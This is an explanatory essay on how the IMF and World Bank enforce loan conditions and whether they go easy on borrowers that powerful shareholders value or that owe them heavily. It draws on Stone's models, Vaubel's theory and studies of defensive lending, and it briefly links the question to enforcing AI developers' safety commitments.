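# Loan Conditions for Strategically Important Borrowers: What the IMF and World Bank Record Shows About Enforcement

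## How conditional loans work and where a lender can be lenient

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lend to governments on condition that those governments change their policies. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether the two lenders enforce their terms when punishing a borrower would do too much harm to them or to the states that own them. The same question matters to people who want AI developers to write safety commitments into contracts, because an investor, customer or government that signed such a contract would have to enforce it. That party would be in the lender's position if it also relied on the developer's systems or had invested heavily in the company.

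Lending is a good place to study the problem because the terms are in writing and the lender has to decide every few months whether to pay. Much of the record is now public. The IMF used to keep its loan documents secret for years, as Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland recount in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2013), but it has posted nearly all of them since 1999. Researchers have also used its database of loan conditions for programmes going back to 1992.

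### What the two institutions do and who controls them

The IMF lends to countries with a balance of payments problem, meaning they are running short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and service their debts. The World Bank finances development in poor and middle-income countries, mostly through projects such as roads and power lines, though it also lends to support policy changes. Conditionality refers to the policy commitments a borrower must meet to receive a loan or keep receiving it. At the IMF, these commitments are meant to fix the problem that led the country to borrow and to make sure it can repay, so that the money is available for the next borrower.

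A few borrowers account for much of IMF lending. In November 2025, the IMF had 21 active programmes worth $115 billion, just over half of it for Mexico, Argentina and Ukraine, according to *The International Monetary Fund*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

Member governments own both the IMF and the World Bank. Each of the IMF's 191 members has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, or capital subscription, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up 5.502 percent of the total. (The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, worth a little under $1.40 in 2026.) The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes. In 2017 it had 16.53 percent, Japan 6.16 percent and China 6.09 percent, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). A further increase in quotas was still waiting for the US Congress in April 2026, according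 to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026), but the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that it would not change the US share. At the World Bank in April 2026, the United States had 16.05 percent of the votes in the arm that lends mainly to middle-income countries. A few months earlier, it had 9.56 percent in the arm for the poorest countries, according to the Bank's figures.

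These shares matter less for individual loans than for the largest decisions. Those decisions, such as amending the founding articles, take 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. A loan needs only a simple majority, both at the IMF, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing, and at the World Bank, according to the Service's *The World Bank*. With a sixth of the votes, the United States can neither approve nor block a loan alone. Any influence it has over particular loans must come from something other than its voting share.

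The Executive Board decides on IMF loans. Member countries, singly or in groups, choose its 25 directors, and the IMF's Managing Director chairs it. The Board usually meets several times a week and works largely from papers that the staff prepare. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), the political scientist Randall Stone reported that votes were almost always unanimous and that directors could not amend a loan, because the staff had already settled it with the borrowing government. Only the borrower's own representative on the Board took part in the negotiations, and directors did not see the confidential briefs that set the negotiators' limits. Officials told Stone the secrecy was necessary because a director might otherwise reveal the staff's bottom line.

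Formally, all this leaves the Managing Director and the staff in charge. Stone argued that in practice it favours the United States, the one shareholder with the means to find out what is going on anyway. The US director routinely interviewed the heads of staff missions to Latin America before they left and after they came back, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. In his account, the other large shareholders mostly let this happen because their interests seldom clashed with American ones, though France and Britain were active on behalf of some African countries. Stone's data end in 2002 and much of his account rests on interviews, so it is better evidence of how shareholders can exert influence than of how much they have today.

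### One loan from request to final payment

Arden, an invented country, has only $3 billion left in its central bank's reserves, and its government asks the IMF for $2.8 billion over three years. After negotiating with IMF staff, the government sets out what it will do in a letter of intent, which goes to the IMF's board. The IMF is to pay the money in seven tranches, or instalments, of $400 million, one on approval and one after each of six half-yearly reviews. A loan of this size is not unusual. Sri Lanka's 2023 programme was for about $3 billion over four years, as reported in Ada Derana's *IMF Executive Board completes Sri Lankas combined Fifth and Sixth Reviews* (2026).

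Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, which the board adopted in 2002 and which still apply, Arden's loan arrangement is legally a decision of the board, not a contract or an international agreement. The staff deliberately avoid contractual language in the documents. If Arden breaks a promise, the IMF's remedy is therefore to stop paying out the loan.

Arden has to raise electricity prices by 20 percent and pass a tighter budget before the board will approve anything. These are prior actions, which a borrower must take before the lender approves or releases money.

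Arden then accepts two performance criteria. Its reserves must reach $4 billion by the end of the first year, and its budget deficit must stay under 4 percent of national income. A performance criterion is a binding target. If the borrower misses it, the next payment stops unless the board grants a waiver. Real programmes have few performance criteria. Bangladesh's $4.7 billion loan came with 20 conditions, but only the floor on reserves and the ceiling on the deficit were performance criteria, according to The Daily Star's *Govt commits to 20 IMF conditions*. Four more were indicative targets, which are also numerical but need no waiver if missed.

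Finally, Arden promises a law on failing banks by month five and audited accounts for the state electricity company by month eleven. These are structural benchmarks, reform commitments that the board weighs at a review. Missing one does not automatically stop payment. The IMF once made some reforms performance criteria too, but it has since abolished these structural performance criteria (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, 2018). A government that fails to pass a promised law therefore no longer needs a waiver.

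The board approves the loan and Arden draws its first $400 million. At the first review, in month six, the numbers are on track but parliament has not passed the banking law. The board sets a new date for the law and pays anyway, bringing the total to $800 million. This is normal. Liberia received its money after the board completed a review in September 2026, even though all six of the benchmarks then due had missed their original deadlines and two were still outstanding, according to allAfrica's *IMF Warns Against Delayed Reforms* (2026).

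At the second review, in month twelve, Arden's reserves stand at $3.8 billion, $200 million short of the target. Under the IMF's rules, the board may grant a waiver only if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, either because the breach is minor or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action. Arden's central bank has stopped selling dollars to prop up the currency. The board accepts that as corrective action, waives the breach and pays, which brings the total Arden has drawn to $1.2 billion. At a similar review in 2026, Ukraine had missed a target for reserves and fallen behind on several reforms. It agreed to corrective actions and new dates, and received about $690 million, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IMF completes 1st review of EFF program for Ukraine* (2026).

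At the same meeting the board lowers Arden's next target for reserves from $4.8 billion to $4.4 billion. A revised target is easy to overlook because, if the board lowers it in time, there is no breach and so no record of the board forgiving one, as there would be with a waiver.

The country then holds an election. By month eighteen the deficit has reached 6 percent of national income and the government refuses to cut it. The staff do not bring the third review to the board, so the review stays open and the borrower does not receive the $400 million. This is a programme suspension, a period in which a borrower that has missed its targets cannot draw on its loan. A suspension requires no vote or announcement.

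In month twenty-five, a new government passes a corrected budget, which the IMF has made a prior action for resuming payment. The board completes the third and fourth reviews together and releases both tranches, totaling $800 million. (Sri Lanka's fifth and sixth reviews also went to the board together, in May 2026.) Arden passes its last two reviews and ends up receiving the full $2.8 billion.

If the new government had also refused, Arden might have cancelled the programme or let it run out, leaving $1.6 billion undrawn. IMF staff call that a permanent interruption, as opposed to a temporary one, after which the programme resumes. In a 2005 review, the IMF reported that permanent interruptions had become rarer but temporary ones had not.

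The World Bank, by contrast, checks conditions before it approves a policy loan. The borrower carries out an agreed list of prior actions, the Bank's board then approves the loan, and the money goes into the government's general budget, usually in a single payment. The Bank used to hold back tranches until borrowers kept later promises, but it has largely stopped doing so. With no later target to miss, there is little to waive, so any leniency has to come before approval, when the Bank can agree to easy actions or treat a half-finished one as done. If the government later reverses course, the Bank's main recourse is to refuse the next loan.

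### Four points at which leniency can enter

Arden's story contains four decisions at which a lender can go easy on a borrower.

1. Approving the loan. The IMF is supposed to lend only if it believes the government will carry out the programme. A lenient lender approves a loan that it expects to go wrong, or a larger one than its rules for very large loans would suggest. This is hard to detect, because a government that expects a refusal may never apply.

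2. Setting the terms. The lender can ask for fewer things, or for easier ones. Researchers can count the conditions, as Dreher and colleagues do, or the policy areas they cover, as Stone does. Difficulty is another matter. A deficit ceiling of 3 percent and a ceiling of 6 percent each count as one condition, and Dreher and colleagues concede that systematic data on severity do not exist. A borrower may also, in exceptional cases, put a commitment in a confidential side letter that goes only to the IMF's management and board.

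3. Judging a breach. The board can grant a waiver, as it has more than once for Argentina, or complete a review although the borrower has missed its benchmarks. It can also revise a target before the borrower misses it. The tests for a waiver are matters of judgement, and judgement can drift: in a paper of 2002, written before the current guidelines, IMF staff admitted that people had come to read the earlier guidance on waivers and prior actions so loosely that it had lost much of its force.

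4. Resuming payment after a suspension. The lender decides how long the borrower waits and what it must do to get back in. Arden waited seven months and had to pass a budget. A more valued borrower might have waited two and sent a letter.

Looking at only one form of leniency can be misleading. A government that has negotiated low targets will seldom need a waiver, so counting only waivers would make it look like a model borrower.

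Leniency does not by itself show favouritism. The IMF's guidelines require it to take account of a country's circumstances and also treat its members uniformly, so a waiver after a drought may be how the rules are meant to work. To show favouritism, a study has to measure how much each borrower matters to powerful states, then test whether those that matter are treated more leniently than those that do not but are in the same economic condition.

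### How researchers measure a borrower's importance

In this literature, a strategically important borrower is a country whose stability or cooperation matters to a major shareholder for reasons other than repayment. The major shareholders are the member states with the most votes, above all the United States. Nobody publishes a list of the countries these shareholders value, so researchers use indirect measures.

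The most common measure of a borrower's strategic importance is UN voting alignment, which is how closely a country's votes in the UN General Assembly match those of another state, usually the United States. It is meant to capture political closeness, and the data are plentiful because every member votes every year. But a government may vote with the United States because it hopes for a loan or has just received one, in which case the loan explains the votes. Political closeness also differs from strategic importance, since a small, loyal ally may matter very little.

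US aid is meant to capture how much the American government is already willing to pay for a country's stability or cooperation. Its weakness as a measure is that aid also goes to countries in trouble. A war or a famine can bring both more aid and gentler treatment from the IMF without one causing the other.

A temporary seat on the UN Security Council avoids much of this problem. The Council has ten elected members, and a country matters more to the major shareholders while it can vote there on sanctions or military action. Dreher and colleagues argue that a great power would want such votes because they lend legitimacy abroad to an aggressive foreign policy and help persuade voters at home that the policy is sound. Africa has three of the ten seats, Eastern Europe has one, and Asia, Latin America and the group of Western European and other states have two each. Regions usually agree on their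 candidates in advance, often by taking turns, and only about a fifth of the elections are contested. Members serve two-year terms under strict term limits. A country's importance therefore rises and falls on a timetable that has little to do with its economy, so researchers can compare the same country with and without the seat.

Selection is still not random. African countries take turns fairly consistently, while in Asia and Latin America the regional powers, Japan and Brazil, win most often. Because the winner is often known well before the vote, Dreher and colleagues count a country as important from the year of its election, not just from the day it takes its seat.

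A Security Council seat also measures only one narrow kind of importance, the value of a country's vote there. A country that has nuclear weapons or borders a war matters to Washington whether or not it sits on the Council, but a study that relies on the seat alone will class it as unimportant in most years.

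## The case that powerful shareholders protect borrowers they value

Randall Stone, the political scientist who described the board's unanimous votes and confidential briefs, argues that IMF staff mostly want to enforce the conditions they write, but that the governments that own the IMF press it to keep paying when a programme goes wrong in a country they value. In his view, the borrower knows in advance that they will. This would explain how friendship with Washington could win a borrower gentler treatment, even though the United States has only a sixth of the IMF's votes and IMF staff write the loan programmes.

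In *Lending Credibility* (2002), Stone makes this case using the former communist countries that borrowed from the IMF in the 1990s, chiefly Russia. The American government wanted democracy and a market economy in Russia more than anything else in the region, so it repeatedly shielded Russia from the IMF's conditions. Stone thought this slowed the reforms Washington wanted. He argued that the IMF changes policy only in countries where it can credibly threaten to withdraw.

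### The players and their choices

Stone modelled the argument mathematically as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choices in every round and consider future rounds when they choose. The players are the IMF, borrowing governments and foreign investors who might put money into those countries. Each government has already signed a programme promising not to run inflationary policies.

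1. Investors decide whether to invest in each country.
2. Each government learns how strongly it is tempted to break its promise, and chooses its policy.
3. The IMF sees what each government did and decides whether to release the next tranche. The money arrives in the following round.

A government gains from the IMF's money and from foreign investment, but it can also gain briefly from breaking its promise to the IMF, for instance by spending freely when an election is near. Stone models the size of this temptation as a random number that changes each round and that only the government can see. Real borrowers sometimes comply and sometimes don't, whereas a government in the model would always do one or the other if the temptation never changed. A changing temptation also fits his country studies, in which a few governments had negotiated in bad faith but far more had meant to comply until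 their politics changed.

Investors want a return that covers the risk that the government will break its promise. The government is tempted to do so partly because it can surprise investors who have already committed their money.

*The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) models an IMF that wants borrowers to keep to their programmes but is also worse off whenever it withholds money. That loss is larger for some countries than for others, and the model represents the difference with a weight for each country that reflects the foreign policy priorities of the IMF's most important members. The model assumes that the IMF has adopted these members' interests, so it does not include them as separate players.

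In Stone's account, the IMF does not worry about losing its money because its resources, like a central bank's, are in principle as large as its owners want them to be. Investors therefore cannot infer from an IMF loan whether the borrower can repay. Stone also does not assume that the IMF knows more about the borrower than the markets do, so investors have reason to care about the IMF's approval only if the IMF would stop paying a government that misbehaved.

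### Why the IMF threatens important borrowers with less

A government breaks its promise when the temptation is greater than the loss it expects, which depends on how long the IMF would suspend its programme. (Stone calls a suspension a punishment interval.) The IMF would therefore like to threaten long suspensions, but borrowers will ignore any threat that it would not want to carry out when the time came.

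Whether the IMF would suspend a loan depends on the value of its reputation and the harm the suspension would do to it. In Stone's model, if the IMF once fails to impose a suspension that everyone expected, all borrowers conclude that it will pay them whatever they do, and they behave accordingly. The IMF therefore loses the same amount whichever country it let off. The harm from a suspension arises only in the IMF's dealings with the suspended country and increases with that country's weight.

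In simplified notation, let *R* be the value of the reputation, *w* the borrower's weight and *C* the cost of a suspension for a borrower with a weight of one. The IMF will carry out the suspension only if

*w* × *C* ≤ *R*.

The IMF can therefore credibly threaten only borrowers with a weight of at most *R*/*C*. A longer suspension has a larger *C*, so the IMF can credibly threaten it against fewer countries.

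In Stone's account, the IMF therefore follows different rules for different borrowers. With ordinary countries it can "hold the line", withholding payment until the government meets its original target. A government that has let policy slip cannot reach that target at once, so it needs two consecutive rounds of good policy before payment resumes. With important countries the IMF plays "tit for tat", resuming payment after one round of better policy and setting an easier target. The book's formal appendix adds a third group, which the IMF pays unconditionally because these countries are so important that even the shorter suspension would harm it more than losing its reputation would.

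An important borrower thus faces a shorter suspension, so it has less to lose from a breach and gives in to temptations that an ordinary borrower would resist. Because the IMF does respond to each breach, it suspends important borrowers more often than ordinary ones, but for less time. Stone remarks that most people would expect a lender reluctant to punish important countries to punish them less often, and that he would not have thought to test for the pattern without the model.

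The IMF can make its threat to suspend important borrowers believable only by shortening the suspension. Keeping the long suspension but imposing it only some of the time would reduce the average harm, but the IMF would still prefer to back out each time the suspension came due, and the borrower would know it.

Stone argues that a lender can openly favour some clients and still keep a reputation for firmness, as long as everyone knows which clients get which treatment. People he interviewed said officials had protested more than once that "Bulgaria is not Russia". Bulgaria could see the IMF treat Russia leniently without expecting the same treatment.

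Strict enforcement also has a drawback. A government that has just broken its terms has already lost its IMF money and its investors, who in the model stay away until it has behaved well twice. It then has less to lose, so it is more likely to break its terms again. This effect is stronger for ordinary countries because they wait longer. A long suspension is therefore better at preventing a first breach than at getting a government to comply again afterward.

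### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the IMF's reputation for firmness is worth 10 units to it. A full suspension means two missed half-yearly payments, and a short one means one. For each missed payment, the IMF loses 3 units if the borrower is ordinary, 8 if it is important, and 12 if it is indispensable, meaning that the major shareholders cannot bear to see it in trouble.

A missed payment costs any borrower 4 units. The gain from breaking the terms is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10.

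| Borrower | Cost to the IMF of a full suspension | Cost to the IMF of a short suspension | Longest suspension the IMF would carry out | How often the borrower breaks its terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 3 | Full | 2 times in 10 |
| Important | 16 | 8 | Short | 6 times in 10 |
| Indispensable | 24 | 12 | None | Every time |

The ordinary borrower would lose 8 units from a full suspension, so it breaks its terms only when it stands to gain more than 8. The IMF suspends the important borrower for half as long, so that borrower would lose only 4 and breaks its terms more often. Over ten occasions when each is in good standing, the IMF suspends the ordinary borrower twice and the important one six times.

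In Stone's model, more important borrowers have their programmes suspended more often, up to a point. Past that point the borrower is indispensable, and its programmes are never suspended. A very important country with no suspensions would therefore not count as evidence against the model, which makes the model harder to refute than the headline result suggests.

The example omits much of the full model, such as discounting of the future. The full model is also debatable, because games like this one have many possible equilibria (sets of strategies in which no player would gain by changing course alone), and Stone chose to study one that resembles the IMF's actual procedures. He says so openly, and the choice is reasonable, but others would have given different results. He also based the model's main features on Russia's dealings with the IMF between 1992 and 1996, so he treats that part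 of the Russian story as an illustration of the model rather than a test of it.

The assumption that one lapse destroys the IMF's whole reputation is surely too strong. If a lapse destroyed only part of it, *R* would be smaller and the IMF could enforce its conditions with fewer countries, but those countries would still be the least important ones. The argument does depend on the IMF having other borrowers. Stone notes that the IMF can sustain its threat against any one country only because it is dealing with all the rest at the same time.

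### Why both sides would gain if the IMF could bind itself

Economists call this a time-consistency problem, in which a threat is worth making in advance but not worth carrying out when the time comes. Stone borrows the standard example, monetary policy. A government wants people to believe it will keep inflation low, but once they have set wages and invested on that belief, it is tempted to let inflation rise. People expect this, so they do not believe the promise. Many countries therefore give control of monetary policy to an independent central bank that does not face the same temptation.

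A government that borrows from the IMF cannot credibly promise to keep the loan's terms, and it goes to the IMF partly to make that promise more believable. But whenever the IMF's shareholders value the borrower, the IMF's own threats are also in doubt, so its involvement adds little credibility.

In this invented example, the IMF would lose less, and the important borrower would behave better, if the IMF could commit itself to full suspensions. Without that commitment, it suspends the borrower six times in ten occasions and loses 8 units each time, or 48 in all. With the commitment, the borrower would break its terms only twice, and the IMF would lose 16 units each time, or 32 in all. But after any particular breach, the IMF would lose 16 units from a full suspension and the reputation is worth only 10, so it will back down if it is free to choose.

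Stone argues that the important borrower would gain as well, because it could make a promise that investors believed and would avoid constant interruptions to its programme. In his model, important countries break their terms more often, so investors charge them higher interest, and American protection ends up hurting them.

The commitment benefits everyone, as Stone presents it, only in some circumstances. In the example, the important borrower gains an average of 1.6 units each time it breaks its terms under lenient enforcement, so it is better off giving that up only if cheaper credit and extra investment are worth more. The IMF gains only if longer suspensions deter breaches. If the borrower lost 2 units from a missed payment instead of 4, full suspensions would reduce breaches only from eight in ten to six in ten. The IMF's losses from suspensions would then rise from 64 units to 96,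 and it would have to value two fewer breaches very highly for the commitment to be worthwhile.

Stone proposes making the IMF more independent of its shareholders, as many central banks are independent of politicians. He says the IMF cannot solve the problem itself, because as long as its decisions reflect what its board wants at the time, it cannot commit to a policy that the board will later regret.

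### How the United States can steer the IMF with a sixth of the votes

The 2002 model assumes that the shareholders have influence. In his 2008 article on IMF conditionality, Stone tried to explain where that influence comes from. He argued that international organisations run both on the formal rules of written procedures and voting rights and on what he called informal governance, unwritten understandings that let the most powerful state get exceptions.

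In this account, the formal rules usually apply. The major shareholders broadly agree that they want sound public finances, open markets and freer trade, and they know that the IMF recruits staff who want the same things. They therefore have little reason to supervise each loan, and the staff design and run programmes in ordinary countries more or less as they see fit.

In an emergency, such as when an allied government is about to fall or Washington needs help with a military operation, the United States cares more about the borrower's stability than about the terms of its loan, so it takes control of the decision. It steps back once the emergency has passed. Stone calls this conditional delegation, because the staff have authority only when the leading state is not using its own.

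A powerful shareholder does not need many votes to protect a borrower. Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company by taking an active part in running it while the other owners do not. The board almost always approves loans as the staff negotiated them, so a shareholder that can shape a proposal before it reaches the board does not need to win a vote. The United States is well placed to do this because the IMF has its headquarters in Washington, and the United States has more diplomats, better information and closer ties to the big banks than any other shareholder.

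Other governments mostly leave this work to the United States, and those that try to join in may not succeed. When Japan tried to involve itself in the programmes for Indonesia and South Korea, the United States firmly rebuffed it.

Washington has reasons to help borrowers it values through the IMF and not through its own aid budget. Stone points out that the IMF can raise more money than the American aid agency, and faster, and that it can lend without a vote in Congress. Avoiding that vote matters a great deal. Stone recalls in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that after the Treasury used one of its own funds as a credit line for Mexico in 1995, Congress limited its freedom to do so. Marc Leland, a senior Treasury official under President Reagan, once described the IMF as "a convenient conduit for U.S. influence".

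"The United States" is also shorthand for several departments that may disagree. When Argentina was close to default in 2001, the State Department and the National Security Council wanted the IMF to keep lending, while the Treasury was at first reluctant. Stone's theory roughly predicts this split, since it is about foreign policy overriding economic judgement. But the split makes outcomes harder to predict, because an outsider who knows that a country matters to Washington still has to guess which department will prevail.

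### Why weaker states put up with it

Stone objects to scholars who regard the IMF as nothing more than an instrument of American power. Countries choose whether to join the IMF and whether to borrow from it, so if it gave in to the United States whenever it mattered, other countries should want nothing to do with it.

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes a bargain between strong and weak member states. The strong state gets temporary control when its interests are at stake. In return, weaker states get a larger share of the formal power in ordinary times than their strength would justify. They also benefit because the strong state stays in the organization and most decisions follow predictable rules. Stone argues that a strong state cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would hurt it badly, because it can always leave and act alone. A weak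 state has no better alternative, so its promises are easier to believe. He adds that members rarely write such a bargain down.

Some weak states also expect to benefit from the exceptions. A government in trouble has few ways to influence the IMF except by appealing to a powerful ally, which will ask for political concessions in return. Even a small, poor country can have something to offer, for instance when a donor wants to send peacekeepers to a neighbouring territory.

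The bargain holds only if the strong state does not use its privilege too often. Each exception makes the IMF look less like a neutral lender, and if there are too many, other countries will find it better to stay away. Stone, writing in 2008, believed this was already happening. He listed cases in which American pressure had damaged the IMF's standing, among them Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Turkey. Many countries had since built up large reserves so that they would not need the IMF again. The IMF had so few borrowers left that it was planning to cut its payroll by 15 percent.

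That evidence is weaker than it looked at the time. The global financial crisis struck within months, borrowers came back, and in 2009 the members agreed to triple the IMF's resources. Countries may have stayed away in the mid-2000s because private credit was cheap, not because they objected to American meddling. Their return also suggests that a country facing a currency crisis has little choice, in which case its consent is weak evidence of whether it thinks the bargain is fair.

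Other scholars accept that informal practices matter but disagree about their purpose. In the journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013, Mareike Kleine argued that the European Union's informal practices arose to accommodate governments with genuine political difficulties at home, and disputed that larger states' power explained them. If the IMF works in the same way, some of what looks like favouritism may be ordinary flexibility towards governments under strain.

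### What should be true if this view is right

Stone developed his predictions mainly against a rival theory from the economist Roland Vaubel. In 1986, Vaubel argued that the IMF is lax because its staff and managers like to make loans, which justify their budget and keep their clients happy. In his account, the shareholders want firm enforcement but cannot get it. If so, the IMF should be strictest with important countries, where the shareholders are watching most closely. Stone expects it to be most lenient with those countries, because that is where the shareholders interfere.

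If Vaubel is right, the shareholders should supervise the IMF more closely and bind it with rigid rules, but closer supervision would make matters worse if Stone is right.

The view also implies that leniency will show up mostly after a suspension has begun. A suspension usually starts without a board decision, but the board has to approve a return to lending and can ease the terms when it does. Suspensions are also common. A survey by IMF researchers, which Stone cites, found that 70 percent of programmes in the 1990s were interrupted for non-compliance at some point. Looking only at whether the IMF suspended a country could therefore miss the favouritism, or even make it look like harshness. Stone's studies of the former communist countries and of Africa found that suspensions were shorter and more frequent for countries that powerful shareholders valued.

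Stone predicts that American involvement will reduce the number of policy areas an IMF programme covers. He thinks American companies have little reason to push that number up by lobbying for conditions that open foreign markets, because the IMF's usual programmes already suit them. He also predicts that American support will matter only when the borrower badly needs the money. Favours from Washington are limited and hard to win, so a borrowing government will save them for an emergency. His 2008 estimates, which cover programmes from the 1990s and early 2000s, supported both predictions.

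The condition about urgent need best distinguishes Stone's theory from its competitors. The theory predicts easier terms only for borrowers that are both in distress and important to Washington. If the IMF were simply lenient toward countries in distress, vulnerable borrowers would get easier terms whether or not Washington cared about them. If its staff wanted to expand their influence, vulnerable borrowers would get the toughest terms, because they are in no position to refuse.

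If powerful shareholders protect borrowers they value, a country's treatment should also change when its usefulness changes but its economy does not. Stone offers Turkey as an example. Its access to IMF loans seemed secure throughout the 1990s, while it was helping the United States contain Iraq, and seemed in doubt after it refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003. Stone is rightly cautious about this example, since one country at two moments proves very little.

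The explanation hardest to separate from this one is that lenders are protecting their own money. The central inequality in Stone's model does not depend on why a lender wants to avoid suspending a loan. A lender that feared for its loans, or for the banks in its shareholders' countries, would also threaten its most important borrowers with lighter penalties, and those borrowers would also break their terms more often. Stone's 2002 book does not help separate the two explanations, because it measures a country's importance partly by its size, and large countries tend to have large debts. By 2004 he had rejected population and national income as measures of influence in Africa, arguing that influence has to be over somebody, so a good measure has to capture a tie to a particular patron. Instead, he used American aid, UN votes and membership of the organisations that link Britain and France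 to their former colonies. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a country that owes its lenders very little but has something a major shareholder wants, such as an airbase or a UN vote. If Stone is right, the IMF should treat that country gently too.

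## The case that lenders are protecting their own money

A lender may have reason to go easy on a country that no powerful government cares about if the country owes it a great deal. Cutting off payments could cause the country to default on an old loan, and banks that had lent to the same government would lose money too. Exposure is what a lender, or its owners' banks and exporters, would lose if the borrower failed. On this view, lenders are more lenient when exposure is greater, and foreign policy has little to do with it.

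The lenders' self-interest could take three forms. IMF and World Bank staff may benefit from lending more, the institutions may want to keep old loans from going bad, and the governments that own the institutions may want to protect their countries' companies.

### Staff who benefit from lending

Every few years, the IMF's members review their quotas, which determine how much it can lend. Vaubel complained that IMF staff like to make loans, and in *Bureaucracy at the IMF and the World Bank* (1996) he expected them to hurry their lending before such a review, since staff who have lent most of the money can argue that they need more. To lend faster, they would ask less of borrowers.

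A lender's budget can depend closely on its loans, as the World Bank's accounts show. The International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, charges a fee in proportion to its loans. *Does IDA Engage in Defensive Lending?* (Geginat and Kraay, 2012) reports that these fees averaged $795 million a year between 2001 and 2006, slightly more than IDA cost to run. They equalled 46 percent of the combined administrative costs of IDA and the Bank's arm that lends mainly to middle-income countries.

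The IMF's incentive to lend before a quota review may not affect the conditions it sets. Breen (2012), in *IMF conditionality and the economic exposure of its shareholders*, studied IMF programmes from 1997 to 2006 and found no fewer binding conditions in years when members reviewed quotas. He also found no link between the number of conditions and an index of the staff's independence from governments, but this is weak evidence because only the budget and staff size components of the index changed in those years. Reforms to the IMF's finances after 2008 weakened the incentive to lend before a review.

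Vaubel's account is also hard to test. Staff who want to lend would ask for fewer conditions, while staff who want more authority over borrowers would ask for more, so the two effects could cancel out in a count of conditions. Even if he is right, staff who like lending would be lenient with almost every borrower, so his account alone doesn't explain why some are treated better than others.

### New loans that repay old ones

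Defensive lending means making a new loan so that the borrower can repay an old one. Suppose a country owes a lender $1 billion and has to pay $100 million this year, $60 million in interest and $40 million in principal. The government can find only $20 million. The lender advances the other $80 million, so the government pays on time and the loan looks healthy in the accounts, but the country now owes $1.04 billion.

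Commercial banks do this to avoid admitting losses. IDA has no share price to protect, but Geginat and Kraay thought it might have other reasons. It gets most of its money from donor governments, which decide every three years how much to give. Donors cannot easily tell whether a road or a school reform did any good, so they may judge IDA by whether its borrowers repay. Arrears also disrupt lending, because the Bank stops considering new loans to a country once a payment is 30 days late and stops paying out existing ones after 60 days. Staff therefore have a reason to make sure that arrears never occur.

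A lender in this position will also find it hard to insist on reform. Ramcharan (2003), in *Reputation, Debt, and Policy Conditionality*, argued that once debts are large, the lender's interest as a creditor can override its interest in enforcing conditions. A government that knows this can reform long enough to build a good reputation, use that reputation to borrow heavily, and stop reforming once it owes so much that the lender is afraid to cut it off. Such a borrower would look diligent in its early programmes and careless in its later ones, even though its politics had not changed.

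The evidence that lenders behave this way is mixed. In *Policy Selectivity Foregone*, Birdsall, Claessens and Diwan (2002) studied official aid and lending to 37 African countries over about two decades. Where debts were low, donors gave more to countries with better policies. That pattern disappeared in countries whose debts exceeded about 63 percent of national income and which owed a large share to multilateral lenders (those owned by many governments, such as the IMF and the World Bank). Within this group, countries with worse policies received more, by about 2 percent of national income on average, after subtracting repayments.

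Birdsall and colleagues concluded that by the mid-1990s donors were themselves in a debt trap. If a country fell behind on its payments to the multilateral lenders, other donors would have to cut it off too, and everyone would see that past aid had failed. This pressure most affected aid from individual governments, which may in effect have been paying so that the IMF and the World Bank got their money back.

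Geginat and Kraay tested whether IDA did the same with its own money. They had an unusual advantage, because IDA starts from an explicit formula when it divides its money between countries. With the weights it used at the end of their sample, the formula was

allocation per person = *A* × policy² ÷ income^0.125

Here policy is the Bank's score for how well a country is run, income is income per person, and *A* scales the total to the available budget. A country with a policy score 10 percent higher gets 21 percent more per person, while a country with twice the income gets about 8 percent less. Lending that doesn't fit the formula might be meant to protect the lender's own money.

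In Geginat and Kraay's data, the link between a country's repayments to IDA and the new money it received from IDA came mostly from a handful of countries that had stopped paying altogether. Among countries with similar policies, incomes and populations, a country whose payments were 10 percent higher relative to its economy received about 3 percent more new money. But when Rwanda fell into arrears around the time of the 1994 genocide, its repayments and IDA's lending collapsed together and then recovered together. Once Geginat and Kraay removed such episodes, which made up less than a tenth of their observations, the link largely vanished.

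They also found no extra lending to IDA's largest debtors, whose default would have embarrassed IDA most, or to badly run countries, which were more likely to have trouble paying. Even the most heavily indebted countries received far more from IDA than they repaid. A lender interested only in its old loans would have given them little more than they repaid.

Geginat and Kraay both worked for the World Bank, which has an interest in the answer, but so did Diwan, whose conclusion was less flattering to the Bank. Geginat and Kraay's finding about large debtors is hard to reconcile with defensive lending, since those are the borrowers IDA would most want to keep from defaulting. But it does not refute the African study, because that study covered all official donors. They also object that Birdsall and colleagues measured debt at the end of the year in which the new lending took place, so a new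 loan raised both figures. That flaw would exaggerate the link between debt and aid, but it does not obviously explain why badly run countries did better than well-run ones with similar debts.

Neither study looked at loan conditions. For the IMF, the closest test is a 2006 study by Celasun and Ramcharan. As Geginat and Kraay describe it, the IMF set less rigorous conditions in countries where it had more money at stake.

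Borrowers usually repay the IMF before their other creditors, so fear of losing its own money probably does not influence the IMF much. A lender worried about losses may also tighten its conditions, since they exist partly to ensure repayment. Leniency protects the lender only when the borrower cannot repay without new money.

### Shielding banks and exporters at home

Private creditors are more exposed to a default because the IMF, the World Bank and foreign governments are repaid first. Sometimes an IMF loan goes straight to these private creditors. According to Breen, the terms of Ghana's 1983 programme required the money to go to the Bank of England and then to Standard Chartered, a British bank, to pay off a short-term loan.

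Investors seem to understand this. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, cite an estimate that banks with large claims on Brazil gained $17.8 billion in market value when the IMF announced a programme for the country in 1998. When the IMF suspended lending to Russia that August, shares in exposed banks fell by about 4 percent. (This is the same Stone who argued that foreign policy explains leniency. He has never claimed that it explains every case.)

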